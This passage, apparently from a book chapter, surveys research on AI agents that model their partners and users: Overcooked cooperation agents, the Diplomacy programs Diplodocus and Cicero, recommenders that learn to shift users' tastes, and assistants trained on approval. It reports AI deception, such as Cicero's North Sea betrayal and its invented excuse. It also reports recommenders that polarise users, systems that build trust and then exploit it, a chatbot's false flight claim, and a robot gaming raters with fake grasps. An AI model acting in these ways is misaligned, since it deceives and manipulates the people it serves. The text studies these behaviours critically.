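Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) showed in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that varied training partners could do much to prepare an agent to work with people, without human data. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that each could develop its own habits. They kept three versions of each agent: one untrained, one halfway to its final score and one fully trained. They then froze these versions and trained a new agent to do as well as possible with the whole collection. Since the partners could no longer change, the new agent had to adapt to them.

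Training with the earlier versions made a large difference. With a simulated human, the new agent and its partner delivered 10.6 dishes per game on average, compared with 4.7 for an agent that had trained only with the finished versions. With an untrained partner, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. People who are new to a game hesitate and stand still a lot, and only the agent that had trained with the earlier, incompetent versions had seen much of that. Deliveries also rose with the number of training partners, from 8.4 with four to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128.

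In a study with 114 people, teams with this agent delivered significantly more dishes than teams with a self-play agent or one trained on human data. People also preferred it as a partner, though their preference for it over the agent trained on human data was barely statistically significant. It moved around more than the other agents, a sign that it blocked people less often, and it used both pots about as evenly as people did. One participant wrote that some partners seemed to know they had to move around him or her, while others got "stuck".

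This is strong evidence that a system can work well with people without data about them, but weaker evidence that such data is of little use. Strouse and colleagues had only five recorded games per kitchen and kept half the data for testing. The agent trained on human data therefore had only one partner, a rather crude imitator of people, while the other agent had 96 partners. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

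People also follow different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an Overcooked agent trained to learn several conventions, and a study of which ones its human partners used. The partners didn't share a single "human" way of playing that a designer could have built in, and the convention that ordinary self-play would have produced worked well in only half of the situations specific to some convention.

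Training with varied artificial partners also has limits. Strouse and colleagues' artificial partners all had the goal of delivering as many dishes as possible, whereas a person may have other preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) discusses an agent that trained with varied partners and still spoiled the plan of a human who wanted to make tomato soup. One remedy is to give the artificial partners arbitrary preferences, such as a bonus or a penalty of 5 points for picking up an onion. The same paper found that networks trained to imitate people covered only part of what people did in three of the kitchens, so an agent that scores well with a simulated human may not do as well with real people.

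Strouse and colleagues measured behaviour but did not examine their agent's internal workings. The agent's success could come from inferring during a game what sort of partner it has, or from using a single flexible routine that works with almost everyone.

### When partner models emerge

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these possibilities apart in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. They trained a general-purpose recurrent network, which carries a summary of past observations from step to step, to play Overcooked with artificial partners. Its only reward was for making soup, apart from some early bonuses for steps such as putting onions in the pot. It had no special component for modelling others, and it never had to predict its partner's actions.

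The partners differed in how fast they could do each of two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving soup. The faster a partner was at a job, the fewer steps it had to wait between actions. The agent couldn't see these speeds, but it had an extra action that told the partner which job to do, and the partner always obeyed. To assign jobs well, the agent had to find out what its partner was good at.

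Mon-Williams and colleagues compared this agent with three others. One had no memory, so it could respond only to what it saw at that moment. Another had a memory but trained with a single partner. The last had a memory and trained with varied partners but could not assign jobs. Its partner switched jobs halfway through so that the agent could observe the partner's speed at both.

With partners it had not met in training, the full agent made more soup than either the agent without a memory or the agent trained with a single partner. It was also better at giving partners the job they did faster. When the researchers replaced a partner halfway through a game with one that had the opposite strengths, soup production fell and then recovered, and the agent moved the new partner mostly to the other job.

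Mon-Williams and colleagues trained simple probes to read a partner's speed from each network's memory, using games with 46 partners. At the start of a game the probes did no better than on random numbers, as expected, because the agent hadn't yet seen its partner do anything. They became more accurate as the game went on. Accuracy was highest for the full agent and much lower for the agent that couldn't assign jobs, whose memory held less about its partners' speeds than that of the agent trained with only one partner.

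The ability to assign jobs could matter because it makes information about the partner useful and because it lets the agent test the partner at both jobs. The agent without this ability still saw its partner do both jobs, so the difference probably comes mainly from how useful the information was. Training with varied partners and plenty of evidence about them was not enough to make the agent store that evidence.

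The probe results call for some caution. Probes could partly read partners' speeds from the memory of the agent trained with one partner, even though that agent had no reason to track them. A network that keeps track of the kitchen will also store some information about whether its partner is fast or slow, just as the wording of a conversation reveals a user's age. How the full agent assigned jobs and recovered after the switch is better evidence that it used its information. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest a more direct test, which is to copy the memory from one game into another and see whether the agent treats its partner accordingly.

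The effect of the agent's speed supports the "only when it matters" in the paper's title. The agent had to wait a fixed number of steps between actions. When the researchers made it faster, it learned a routine that ignored its partner, presumably because it could do most of the cooking alone. When they made it slower, it had trouble learning anything effective. A system that can do the task without its user may therefore not need to model the user.

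In the last experiment, "blind" agents sensed only their own position, the direction they faced and what they were holding. Their partners prepared ingredients with varying competence, from nearly perfect to completely random. A blind agent could still learn about its partner, for instance by finding out whether there was soup to collect. Across five kitchens, agents with a memory and varied training partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode. Those trained with a single partner delivered 5.8, and those without a memory delivered 1.08.

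Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that partner models emerged even in the blind agents, but they base this on the scores and report no probe of the agents' memory. The gap between 9.43 and 1.08 is hard to interpret because a blind cook needs memory just to keep track of the kitchen. The comparison with 5.8 is fairer because both agents could remember. It suggests that the agent scoring 9.43 had learned to cope with different levels of competence, but it could have done this by reacting to missing soup, without any lasting estimate of its partner's ability.

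The full agent in the main experiment seems to have a strategic user model, though a very simple one. It predicts how much work will follow if it assigns a job, and assigns jobs accordingly. The partner always obeys, so the agent never has to predict whether it will agree to a job. The partners are also artificial, and each works at a constant speed. The experiment is therefore good evidence about when training produces such a model, but it provides little evidence about how detailed a model of a real person would be.

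### One policy or several

Varied partners give an agent a reason to learn about the one it is playing with, as they did for the agents that came to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) show in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* that variety may not be enough to make an agent do so. Their game has 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals. Bob gains 1 for guessing the number correctly and loses 1 for a wrong guess, and either player can sit the round out for 0. Bob learns the true number after every round.

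Twenty-four codes give each number its own signal, and Bob doesn't know which one Alice uses. If he guessed blindly, he would lose half a point per round on average. But if he waits to guess until he has seen three of the signals explained, he can work out the fourth and guess correctly from then on, for an average total of about 12 points. This strategy is easy to describe and works for all 24 codes. Yet when Ni and colleagues trained a single Bob with a growing number of different Alices, training increasingly produced a fixed compromise instead.

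To solve this, they build a model of the user into the system. They group the training partners by how well one can replace another. If two pairs each score 10 together and 4 after swapping partners, their similarity is 0.4. They train a specialist for each group, along with a network that predicts a partner's intentions, such as fetching an onion. During a game, those predictions determine which specialist takes over. In Overcooked, this system beat a single agent trained with all the partners, and its lead grew with the number of training partners.

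Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Social Learning*, prove that a model that fits past interactions better can lead to worse decisions after the other player changes. This can happen because an agent sees only the reactions to its own actions. Suppose it always serves the soup. Two partners who both keep filling the pot look identical to it, although one would take over serving if the agent stopped and the other would not. Treating them as one type does not make its predictions less accurate until the agent has to do something else. The proof constructs one such case but does not show how common such cases are.

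### Diplomacy without messages

Overcooked players share a single score, while most dealings between people mix common and opposed interests. The board game Diplomacy has this mix. Seven players fight over 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and reveal their orders simultaneously. A unit can support another player's attack or defence, and progress nearly always depends on such help, even though only one player can win outright. In the "no-press" version, players cannot send messages and have to communicate through their moves.

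*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, a program that learned by self-play without human data. DORA became superhuman in a two-player version of the game, but its results in the full game depended on who else was playing. A program based on human play lost badly against six copies of DORA, while a single DORA did no better than average against six programs based on human play. The size of the full game was probably not the main obstacle, since DORA succeeded in the two-player version, which also has an enormous number of possible moves.

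Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept the self-play but tied it to human behaviour. They first trained a network to imitate recorded human games. It gives each possible action $a$ a probability $\tau(a)$. Each simulated player then looks for a policy $\pi$ with a high expected score, minus a penalty for departing from the imitation:

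$$u(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau).$$

Here $u$ is the expected score, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ is from $\tau$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. As the search continues, the policy approaches

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average score that action $a$ would have earned against the moves that the search has considered for the other players. In words, the program starts from what a person would probably do and gives extra weight to whatever scores well.

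Suppose people choose a cautious move 90% of the time and a bold one 10% of the time, and the expected scores are 0.20 and 0.25. If $\lambda$ is very large, the formula reproduces these human frequencies. Lowering $\lambda$ gives more weight to the expected score, so the bold move's probability rises to 15% at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 94% at $\lambda = 0.01$.

The resulting program, Diplodocus, models the other players as a mixture of types, with $\lambda$ between 0.0001 and 0.1, but after the first turn it chooses its own orders with $\lambda = 0.0001$. It thus expects the other players to act roughly as humans do and chooses a nearly optimal response. The same method also trains a second network to estimate the value of each position if everyone continues to play like a strong human.

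Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which one. If all seven players were equally good, each would score 14.3% on average. The ranks below are among the 43 people and programs that played at least five games.

| Program | How it learned | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
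| Diplodocus-High | Self-play held close to human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play held close to human play, with a looser tie for some simulated players | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Learned the best response to imitated humans | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 32 |

With 50 games per program, the margins of error are wide. Bakhtin and colleagues accept that the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which player was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program, and all three picked a version of it as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

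BRBot also had a user model, but it treated people as exact copies of the imitation network, including blunders that real players mostly avoid. Against a varied set of other programs, it averaged 18%, compared with 28 or 29% for Diplodocus. Assuming that people follow custom but rarely make game-losing mistakes seems to predict play better than imitation alone.

Human data also has to stay in the training process. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program's networks on human games, then continued with unrestricted self-play. The longer the self-play went on, the worse the program became at predicting human moves, and it ended up far weaker than Diplodocus against human-like opponents. A company that fine-tunes a system by self-play can't assume that the system will retain what it learned about people.

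Because all players submit their orders simultaneously, nobody can react to Diplodocus's move in the same turn. Its search therefore predicts what people will do that turn, but not how they will react to its move. The network that values positions has to account for their reactions in later turns. This makes the user model strategic, but only implicitly, and only because training rewards the outcome of the whole game. Training that rewarded only the territory gained each turn would do much less to discourage attacks that lose Diplodocus an ally.

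### How Cicero chose its messages

Players' reactions matter far more when the game includes messages, since a message affects the game only through what its reader does. Meta's researchers described Cicero, a program for the full version of Diplomacy, in the journal *Science* in November 2022. On each turn, Cicero predicted every player's orders from the board and its own conversations with that player. It started with a model trained on human games to predict orders from players' messages to each other, then adjusted the predictions by expected value, much as Diplodocus does. It chose its own orders in response to these predictions, with a weaker pull towards the orders its conversations suggested it would give.

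A language model then wrote messages based on a plan, which consisted of the orders Cicero intended to give and the orders it sought from the recipient. Some filters removed drafts that were nonsense or contradicted the plan. Another estimated how all the players would act after a given message, and discarded the message if it would make Cicero's intended orders worth less. This last filter is a very direct example of a strategic user model.

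Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league with 82 people. It averaged more than double its opponents' score and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. It is less clear how much its messages contributed to this. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran about two dozen more games between people and Cicero for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). They found that Cicero consistently outplayed people but was limited as a communicator because it had difficulty with persuasion and deception. Its success seems to have depended more on predicting what people would do than on persuading them to do something else.

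### Whether Cicero deceived people

Meta's researchers described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the people it talked to. They had trained it to connect messages to plans using human play that appeared truthful. Mike Lewis, one of the developers, said Cicero never backstabbed intentionally, because its messages matched its plans when it sent them, though it sometimes changed those plans later.

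Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in *AI Deception* (2023), using records of Cicero's games. In one, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany on a plan to move into the North Sea at England's expense. It then told England it would help defend the North Sea against an invasion, and reported back to Germany once England was reassured. A change of mind can't easily explain this, because the plan with Germany came before the promise to England. In another game, Cicero attacked a player it had an agreement with, and said it had expected that player to betray it first. After a technical fault took it offline for ten minutes, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

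The two sides are partly using different tests. Lewis's claim is about whether a message matched Cicero's plan when Cicero sent it. Park and colleagues count a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of a goal other than the truth, regardless of intent. A program can pass the first test and fail the second if it promises peace while planning to keep it, then recalculates ten minutes later and attacks. A partner who relied on that promise is no better off than if the program had lied. Cicero's design made this likely, because it treated its own conversations as less binding than it expected other players to treat theirs.

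The North Sea episode is the strongest evidence against the developers' claims, because it seems to fail both tests. Cicero's excuse about a girlfriend is the weakest evidence of strategy. Cicero had learned to write from human players, who make excuses when they have been away, and it could write this one without predicting what the reader would do next.

The filter for harmful messages matters more than either, though it produced no lies that can be quoted. An honest warning of an attack gives the victim time to defend, which lowers the value of the attack, so the filter tended to remove such warnings. Cicero could therefore keep a player unsuspecting without writing anything false. Human players routinely do this, and the rules allow it, but Cicero's developers had set out to make it honest, and it still withheld information because of how people would react.

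## Recommender systems that can change what users want

A game of Diplomacy ends after a few hours, and Cicero had nothing to gain from changing what its opponents wanted afterwards. A video app may choose what a user watches for years, which is long enough to affect the user's tastes. A recommender rewarded for the next click only needs to predict the user's current tastes, but one rewarded for engagement over months can also gain by making those tastes easier to satisfy.

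An invented example with two evenings shows the difference. A viewer clicks on a cookery video with probability 0.6 and on a conspiracy video with probability 0.4. Cookery videos leave her tastes as they are, but seeing one conspiracy video raises her probability of clicking on the next to 0.9. A recommender that maximises the next click shows her cookery on both evenings and gets 1.2 clicks on average. Conspiracy videos on both evenings would bring in 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 clicks. With a discount factor of $\delta$, they are the better choice when

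$$0.4 + 0.9\,\delta > 0.6 + 0.6\,\delta,$$

that is, when $\delta$ exceeds two thirds.

To learn this, the recommender must also be able to connect the two evenings. If its training data record every visit as a new user's, the viewer on the second evening looks like someone who has always liked conspiracy videos, and training does not credit her click to the first evening's recommendation.

A short horizon doesn't prevent her tastes from changing, however. If she had started with a probability of 0.65 for conspiracy videos, the short-sighted recommender would have shown her one on the first evening and changed her tastes just as much. Short-horizon training only removes the reward for seeking out such changes. Dean and colleagues point out that common recommender designs describe each viewer's preferences by a list of numbers and treat those preferences as fixed, so they don't account for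 changes in taste at all.

Companies have good commercial reasons to lengthen the horizon. Xue, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *PrefRec*, describe a training method developed partly at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. They want people to watch more on each visit and to come back more often. Since nobody can trace either result to a single recommendation, they train a network to share out the credit. A teacher, who can be a person or a program, compares two records of user activity and picks the better one. The network assigns a reward to every recommendation, and training adjusts these rewards to fit the teacher's choices according to

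$$P(\text{teacher prefers record 1}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_0}+e^{R_1}},$$

where $R_0$ and $R_1$ are the total rewards in the two records. A record whose total is higher by 1 should win 73% of the time.

The teacher prefers records in which a user becomes more active, which Xue and colleagues take as a sign of satisfaction. But the viewer who came to like conspiracy videos also became more active. The teacher can't tell from activity alone whether the app has served a user better or changed what she likes.

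### A recommender that learned to polarise its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that can change what its user wants. It makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for every click. The user has a separate probability of clicking on each source. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 0.4 probability of clicking on left-wing items and a 0.1 probability for each of the other two kinds. The other users in training are a moderate left-wing user, a centrist, and two right-wing users whose probabilities mirror those of the left-wing users.

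Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that people who see material from the opposing side move further towards their own. In their model, every right-wing recommendation multiplies a left-wing user's probability of clicking on left-wing items by a random factor that averages more than 1, until the probability reaches 0.75. This greatly simplifies a 2018 finding by Christopher Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

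If the factor were always 1.1, a recommender that showed the strong left user 30 left-wing items would get 12 clicks on average. If it showed her seven right-wing items first, it would get only 0.7 clicks from them, but her probability of clicking on a left-wing item would rise to 0.75. The remaining 23 recommendations, all left-wing, would then get about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

The recommender observes only how many items it has recommended from each source and how many of them the user clicked on, not the user's probabilities or politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained it with Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward from each action in each situation. They used a basic version that provably approaches the best policy, instead of the neural-network version more common in industry, because they wanted to know whether the best policy involved changing the user.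 The discount factor was 0.999, so the last click counted almost as much as the first.

With left-wing users, the trained recommender showed mostly centrist and left-wing items for roughly the first quarter of the episode, which revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing items, although these users rarely clicked on them. For the rest of the episode it showed mostly left-wing items to the users, who were now further to the left. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same strategy on users whose probabilities had not appeared in training. It recommended centrist items to the centrist user, because nothing in the simulation could change that user's tastes.

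Kasirzadeh and Evans say a recommender exploits "user tampering" if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on tastes. In that world, there would be no point in showing right-wing items to someone the recommender had already identified as left-wing. The recommender therefore models its users strategically, even though its model consists only of estimated rewards. It infers what kind of user it has and chooses items by how they will change that user's later clicks.

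A much simpler program earned similar rewards. It recommended at random for the first ten rounds and then always used whichever source had the best record so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans see this as evidence that a recommender can do well without exploiting user tampering, and they find it worrying that repeated training still led to the unsafe policy. But about a third of the simple program's random recommendations came from the opposing side, so it polarised users too, though as a side effect of choosing at random. A program that avoided opposing items would be a better test of how much reward a recommender loses by not changing users' politics.

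They also used causal analysis to consider whether known safeguards would help, but did not test the safeguards in the simulation. Researchers had designed most of them to prevent reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the function that scores it. Several work only if whatever the system is supposed to satisfy has no influence on what the system observes next. A recommender can't meet that condition, because it learns from clicks, which depend on the user's tastes.

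Another safeguard is to fix a model of the user's tastes at the start and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts, rather than for actual clicks. Changing the user's tastes would then not increase the reward. But the model would go out of date, so someone who became interested in politics for her own reasons would still get very few political articles. To update the model safely, designers would have to separate the changes the recommender caused from those that would have happened anyway.

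### Short-sighted learners in a long-sighted process

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that a short horizon can be hard to enforce, so training a recommender only for the next click may not stop it from changing what users want. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. A recommender that aims to predict clicks accurately could cause one by making its users' interests more predictable or by driving away the users who are hardest to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist.

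One of their tests is a Prisoner's Dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is as follows:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by ½ now and raises it by 1 in the next round. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, compared with −½ for one that always defects. Cooperation is the undesirable behaviour here because it stands for giving up a click today to make the user more profitable tomorrow. A myopic agent should always defect, and agents that Krueger and colleagues trained in the ordinary way, with a discount factor of zero, almost always did.

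Adding population-based training changed the results. This method trains many learners at once, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still trained only on its immediate reward, but in large populations the learners often learned to cooperate, especially when replacements were frequent. The method compared learners after their earlier moves had affected their later rewards, so it favoured those whose earlier moves had raised those rewards.

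This happened even when the outer process compared learners after every round. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so its latest reward tends to include the benefit of that earlier cooperation. A simple myopic Q-learner can make the same mistake without an outer process. Ten of 30 such learners ended up cooperating most of the time when started from one specially chosen point. They rarely changed their behaviour, so they mostly cooperated after cooperating and defected after defecting, which made defection look less attractive than it was.

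Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment after every round. If one learner cooperates and all the others defect, then without swapping the cooperator soon gets a reward of 0 per round while the others get −½, so the outer process copies the cooperator. With swapping, the cooperator always enters a copy that a defector has just left, and gets −1. The learner that enters the copy the cooperator left gets ½. The cooperator now has the worst results, so the outer process removes it.

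Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training in most of these tests, though cooperation still reached 20% in some tests with only ten learners. Swapping worked less well in a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. There, putting an article at the top of the page increases readers' interest in its subject, and readers who like the top article use the service more. Each recommender learns only to predict the next click. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders, with and without an outer process that copied the most accurate ones every ten steps.

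The outer process made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made the readers change faster and their interests change more in total. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with the outer process caused larger changes than equally accurate ones trained without it. Swapping the recommenders between audiences didn't noticeably reduce these changes. Krueger and colleagues think swapping suits this setting poorly, because the audiences grow apart and a recommender that has adapted to one then has to serve another.

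A company could create an outer process of this kind without any special algorithm. Suppose its engineers try two recommenders for three months, each with its own group of users, and keep the one with the better figures. Both may have been trained only on the next click, but the engineers are selecting for anything that raised the figures over three months, including changes in users' tastes. Moving users between the two recommenders every day would remove much of this effect, but it would also make it hard to notice if one of them had helped people discover music they came to love.

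### Predicting a change in order to prevent it

Micah Carroll, who had earlier led the Overcooked experiments, worked on separating the preference changes a recommender causes from those that would happen anyway. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that companies estimate a recommender's effect on people's preferences before releasing it, and train it to avoid suspicious changes.

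A list of numbers $u_t$ represents a user's preferences at time $t$, and another list, $x_t$, represents the item she chooses. Her engagement is $u_t \cdot x_t$, which is high when the two lists match. A neural network trained on records of what people saw and chose infers how their preferences change. Designers can then test a new recommender on users simulated by the network. The network predicts each choice, adds it to the simulated user's history, and predicts how she will respond to the next recommendation.

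To discourage manipulation, Carroll and colleagues judge each item by three sets of preferences at once:

$$u_t \cdot x_t + \nu_1\, u_0 \cdot x_t + \nu_2\, \tilde u_t \cdot x_t.$$

Here $u_0$ stands for her initial preferences, and $\tilde u_t$ for the preferences she would have developed if the recommendations had been random, a rough substitute for having no recommender. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the importance of these two comparisons. An item that matches only her current preferences scores well on the first term and badly on the others. The last term matters because people's preferences also change without a recommender, and a recommender scored only on their original preferences would be rewarded for preventing that change.

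Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who gradually adapt their preferences to the content they expect to see. Some preferences make these users' choices less random, so a recommender can engage them more easily. Training with a long horizon pushed most users towards one such set of preferences, and myopic training pushed them the same way but less strongly. The table gives the total for each measure over ten steps, with equal weights for the penalised recommenders.

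| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that engaged users most was worth almost nothing to them by the standard of their original preferences. The penalty largely corrected this but reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30%. A company might find that loss hard to accept, although the remaining engagement was only 8% below the ordinary myopic recommender's.

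These figures come from recommenders trained on the simulated users. A real company can't observe preferences directly, and training an unsafe recommender on customers would be risky, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the training with the network's imaginary users. The penalised recommender did almost as well as before, with a sum of 15.52 over the three measures instead of 16.05. But the network overestimated the unpenalised recommender's sum as 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. Its estimates still ranked the two correctly, but a company that used them to enforce a minimum score could approve a recommender that the true score would have ruled out.

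This safeguard requires a strategic user model that is hard to build, because it must predict how people would respond to recommenders nobody has used yet. Without the penalty, a company could use the same model to find the most profitable way to change its users. Krueger and colleagues would rather keep incentives to change users hidden than reward a system for preserving people's preferences, since good arguments and new evidence also change people's minds.

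### Simulated users and real people

All of these users are simulated, and the researchers built in the effects that the recommenders exploited. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that opposing views polarise people. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may differ. The simulations are good evidence that a recommender can learn through training to change users if there is a way to do so. They can't establish whether real people can be changed enough for the recommender to benefit.

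There is separate evidence that content changes people. Besides the work on polarisation, Krueger and colleagues cite experiments in which seeing a false news story once made people more likely to believe it. But to learn how to change its users, a recommender has to detect such effects among everything else that happens in their lives. Xue and colleagues describe the signals of long-term engagement as sparse, delayed and random, which makes learning from them difficult. A real recommender could therefore have an incentive to change people but fail to learn how.

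A company might also want to change its users on purpose. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) studied this, again in a simulation, using rewards designed to encourage manipulation. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained systems to steer people and then tested those systems on real participants.

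In Dezfouli and colleagues' first experiment, people repeatedly chose between two squares and earned a cent whenever their choice produced a smiley face. Before each choice, the system decided which squares would produce one if chosen. It aimed to make people prefer one square, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each over the game. The researchers trained a small network to imitate 484 people who had played an earlier version of the game, then used reinforcement learning to train the system against this network.

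When 157 new people played, they chose the target square 70% of the time, although both squares had the same number of rewards. The system had learned to put rewards on the target when people were likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards at the same time, so that people never saw those rewards. The system had achieved 76% against the network that simulated people, so most of the effect carried over to real people.

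The accuracy of the user model mattered a great deal. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a system to steer Q-learning programs, and it succeeded about 73% of the time. The same system succeeded only 58% of the time with the network that imitated people, so training on one kind of learner helped little with the other.

The second experiment tested attention. People had to press a key when they saw a common shape and do nothing when they saw a rare one. The system chose only the order of the shapes, and people made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The system received no information about the individual participant in this experiment, although CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency where Dezfouli worked, described the machine as gaining insights from participants' responses during the games. The system relied entirely on a model of people in general,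 which is enough for a strategic user model even when the system cannot observe the individual.

In the third experiment, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could entrust any part of it to the system. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the system decided how much to give back. One version, trained to maximise its own earnings, was generous at first, then repaid much less, and kept everything in the last round. A system that considered only the current round would have kept everything from the start, because repayments can only increase its earnings in later rounds. Another version, trained to make both sides' earnings equal, also built up trust early but used that trust to narrow the gap between their earnings.

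These experiments partly answer the objection about simulated users. Records of ordinary behaviour were enough to build a model of people, and a system trained only on that model could steer new people. Recommender companies have far more such records. But Dezfouli and colleagues rewarded their systems for steering people, whereas a recommender would have to learn that steering increases engagement. The systems also changed what people did in short games, which is much easier than changing someone's tastes for months.

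The best evidence about deployed recommenders would come from randomly assigning users to short-horizon and long-horizon versions and later measuring their tastes outside the app. Public results of this kind are hard to find. The measures Xue and colleagues want to improve can't replace them, because people may visit more often whether an app has learned their tastes or changed them. It is reasonable to take the incentive seriously, but there is little basis for saying how much commercial recommenders have changed users' tastes because of it.

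### Users who choose their clicks

Users can look ahead too. Many people have scrolled past a video they would have liked so that the app wouldn't show them more of the same, which is a mild form of strategic teaching. In the word game that Çelikok and colleagues studied, the program did better when it took into account that players might choose their answers to steer its next question. This suggests that people do steer such systems, at least when they are trying to help.

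Suppose a viewer would get 1 unit of enjoyment from a celebrity video, but expects a click to bring ten more, each replacing something she would enjoy 0.2 units more. She would lose 2 units later by clicking, so she scrolls past. A recommender that treats clicks as a direct measure of enjoyment would infer that she dislikes celebrity videos. That inference is wrong, but it leads the recommender to show her the selection she wants.

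The mistake becomes visible when the company changes the recommender. If an update means that a click brings only three more celebrity videos, the loss from clicking is 0.6 units, so she starts to click. Her tastes have not changed, but her record now suggests a sudden new interest. Someone looking for preference changes caused by the recommender might count this as one.

That is a problem for the method of Carroll and colleagues, which assumes that people choose according to how much they would enjoy each item now. They found that their estimates held up fairly well under one incorrect assumption about how people choose, and that poor predictions of choices were a useful warning of such errors. But a network could correctly predict that this viewer will scroll past and still infer the wrong reason, so its predictions might not reveal the error.

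A recommender trained for the next click only has to predict whether a viewer will click, not why. With a longer horizon, the reason can matter. Suppose half of an app's viewers enjoy celebrity videos, but 40% of that half avoid clicking on them. Then 30% of all viewers click and 70% don't, but two in seven of those who don't click would enjoy an occasional celebrity video. A recommender that treats not clicking as a lack of interest will never offer them one.

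The company could find these viewers by labelling a few videos as having no effect on later recommendations. Those who had been holding back could then click freely, much as the buyers in Amin and colleagues' auctions had no reason to lie in rounds that didn't affect future prices. The company would have to keep its word, though. If these clicks led to more celebrity videos, viewers would soon go back to scrolling past them.

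## Assistants trained on their users' approval

Developers can ask people which of a system's attempts looks better and train the system on the answers, instead of inferring what people want from their clicks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught simulated robots and game-playing programs this way. Non-experts compared pairs of short clips, and the systems learned to behave in ways the raters preferred. The raters had to judge less than 1% of what the systems did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach some complex new behaviours.

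The method sometimes taught the wrong behavior. OpenAI reported that a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects instead held its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping.

Trial and error can produce this trick without any information about people. Suppose that early in training, 2 attempts in 100 are real grasps, and in another 10 the hand happens to stop in front of the object. If raters can't tell the difference, five out of six approved attempts are false, so training mostly reinforces false grasps. The training process does include a user model, which learns to predict which clip a rater will prefer, but the finished robot doesn't need one and would hold its hand in the same place if nobody were watching.

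Developers usually build a booking or counselling assistant by tuning a general language model, which has already learned a great deal about people from text, even if the assistant's job is narrow. The question is whether training for that job makes the assistant use this information strategically.

### Information about users and its use

The probes in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* could read a user's age or education from a chatbot's activations, but this didn't show that the chatbot used the information. To test that, the researchers changed the activations. For each of four traits, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on the trait. The chatbot answered each question twice, with its activations pushed first towards one group and then towards a contrasting one, such as adolescents and older adults. GPT-4 then tried to match the two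 answers to the groups. With the probes that worked best for steering the answers, it matched 93 to 100% of the pairs correctly.

Some of the effects were unwelcome. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's economic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

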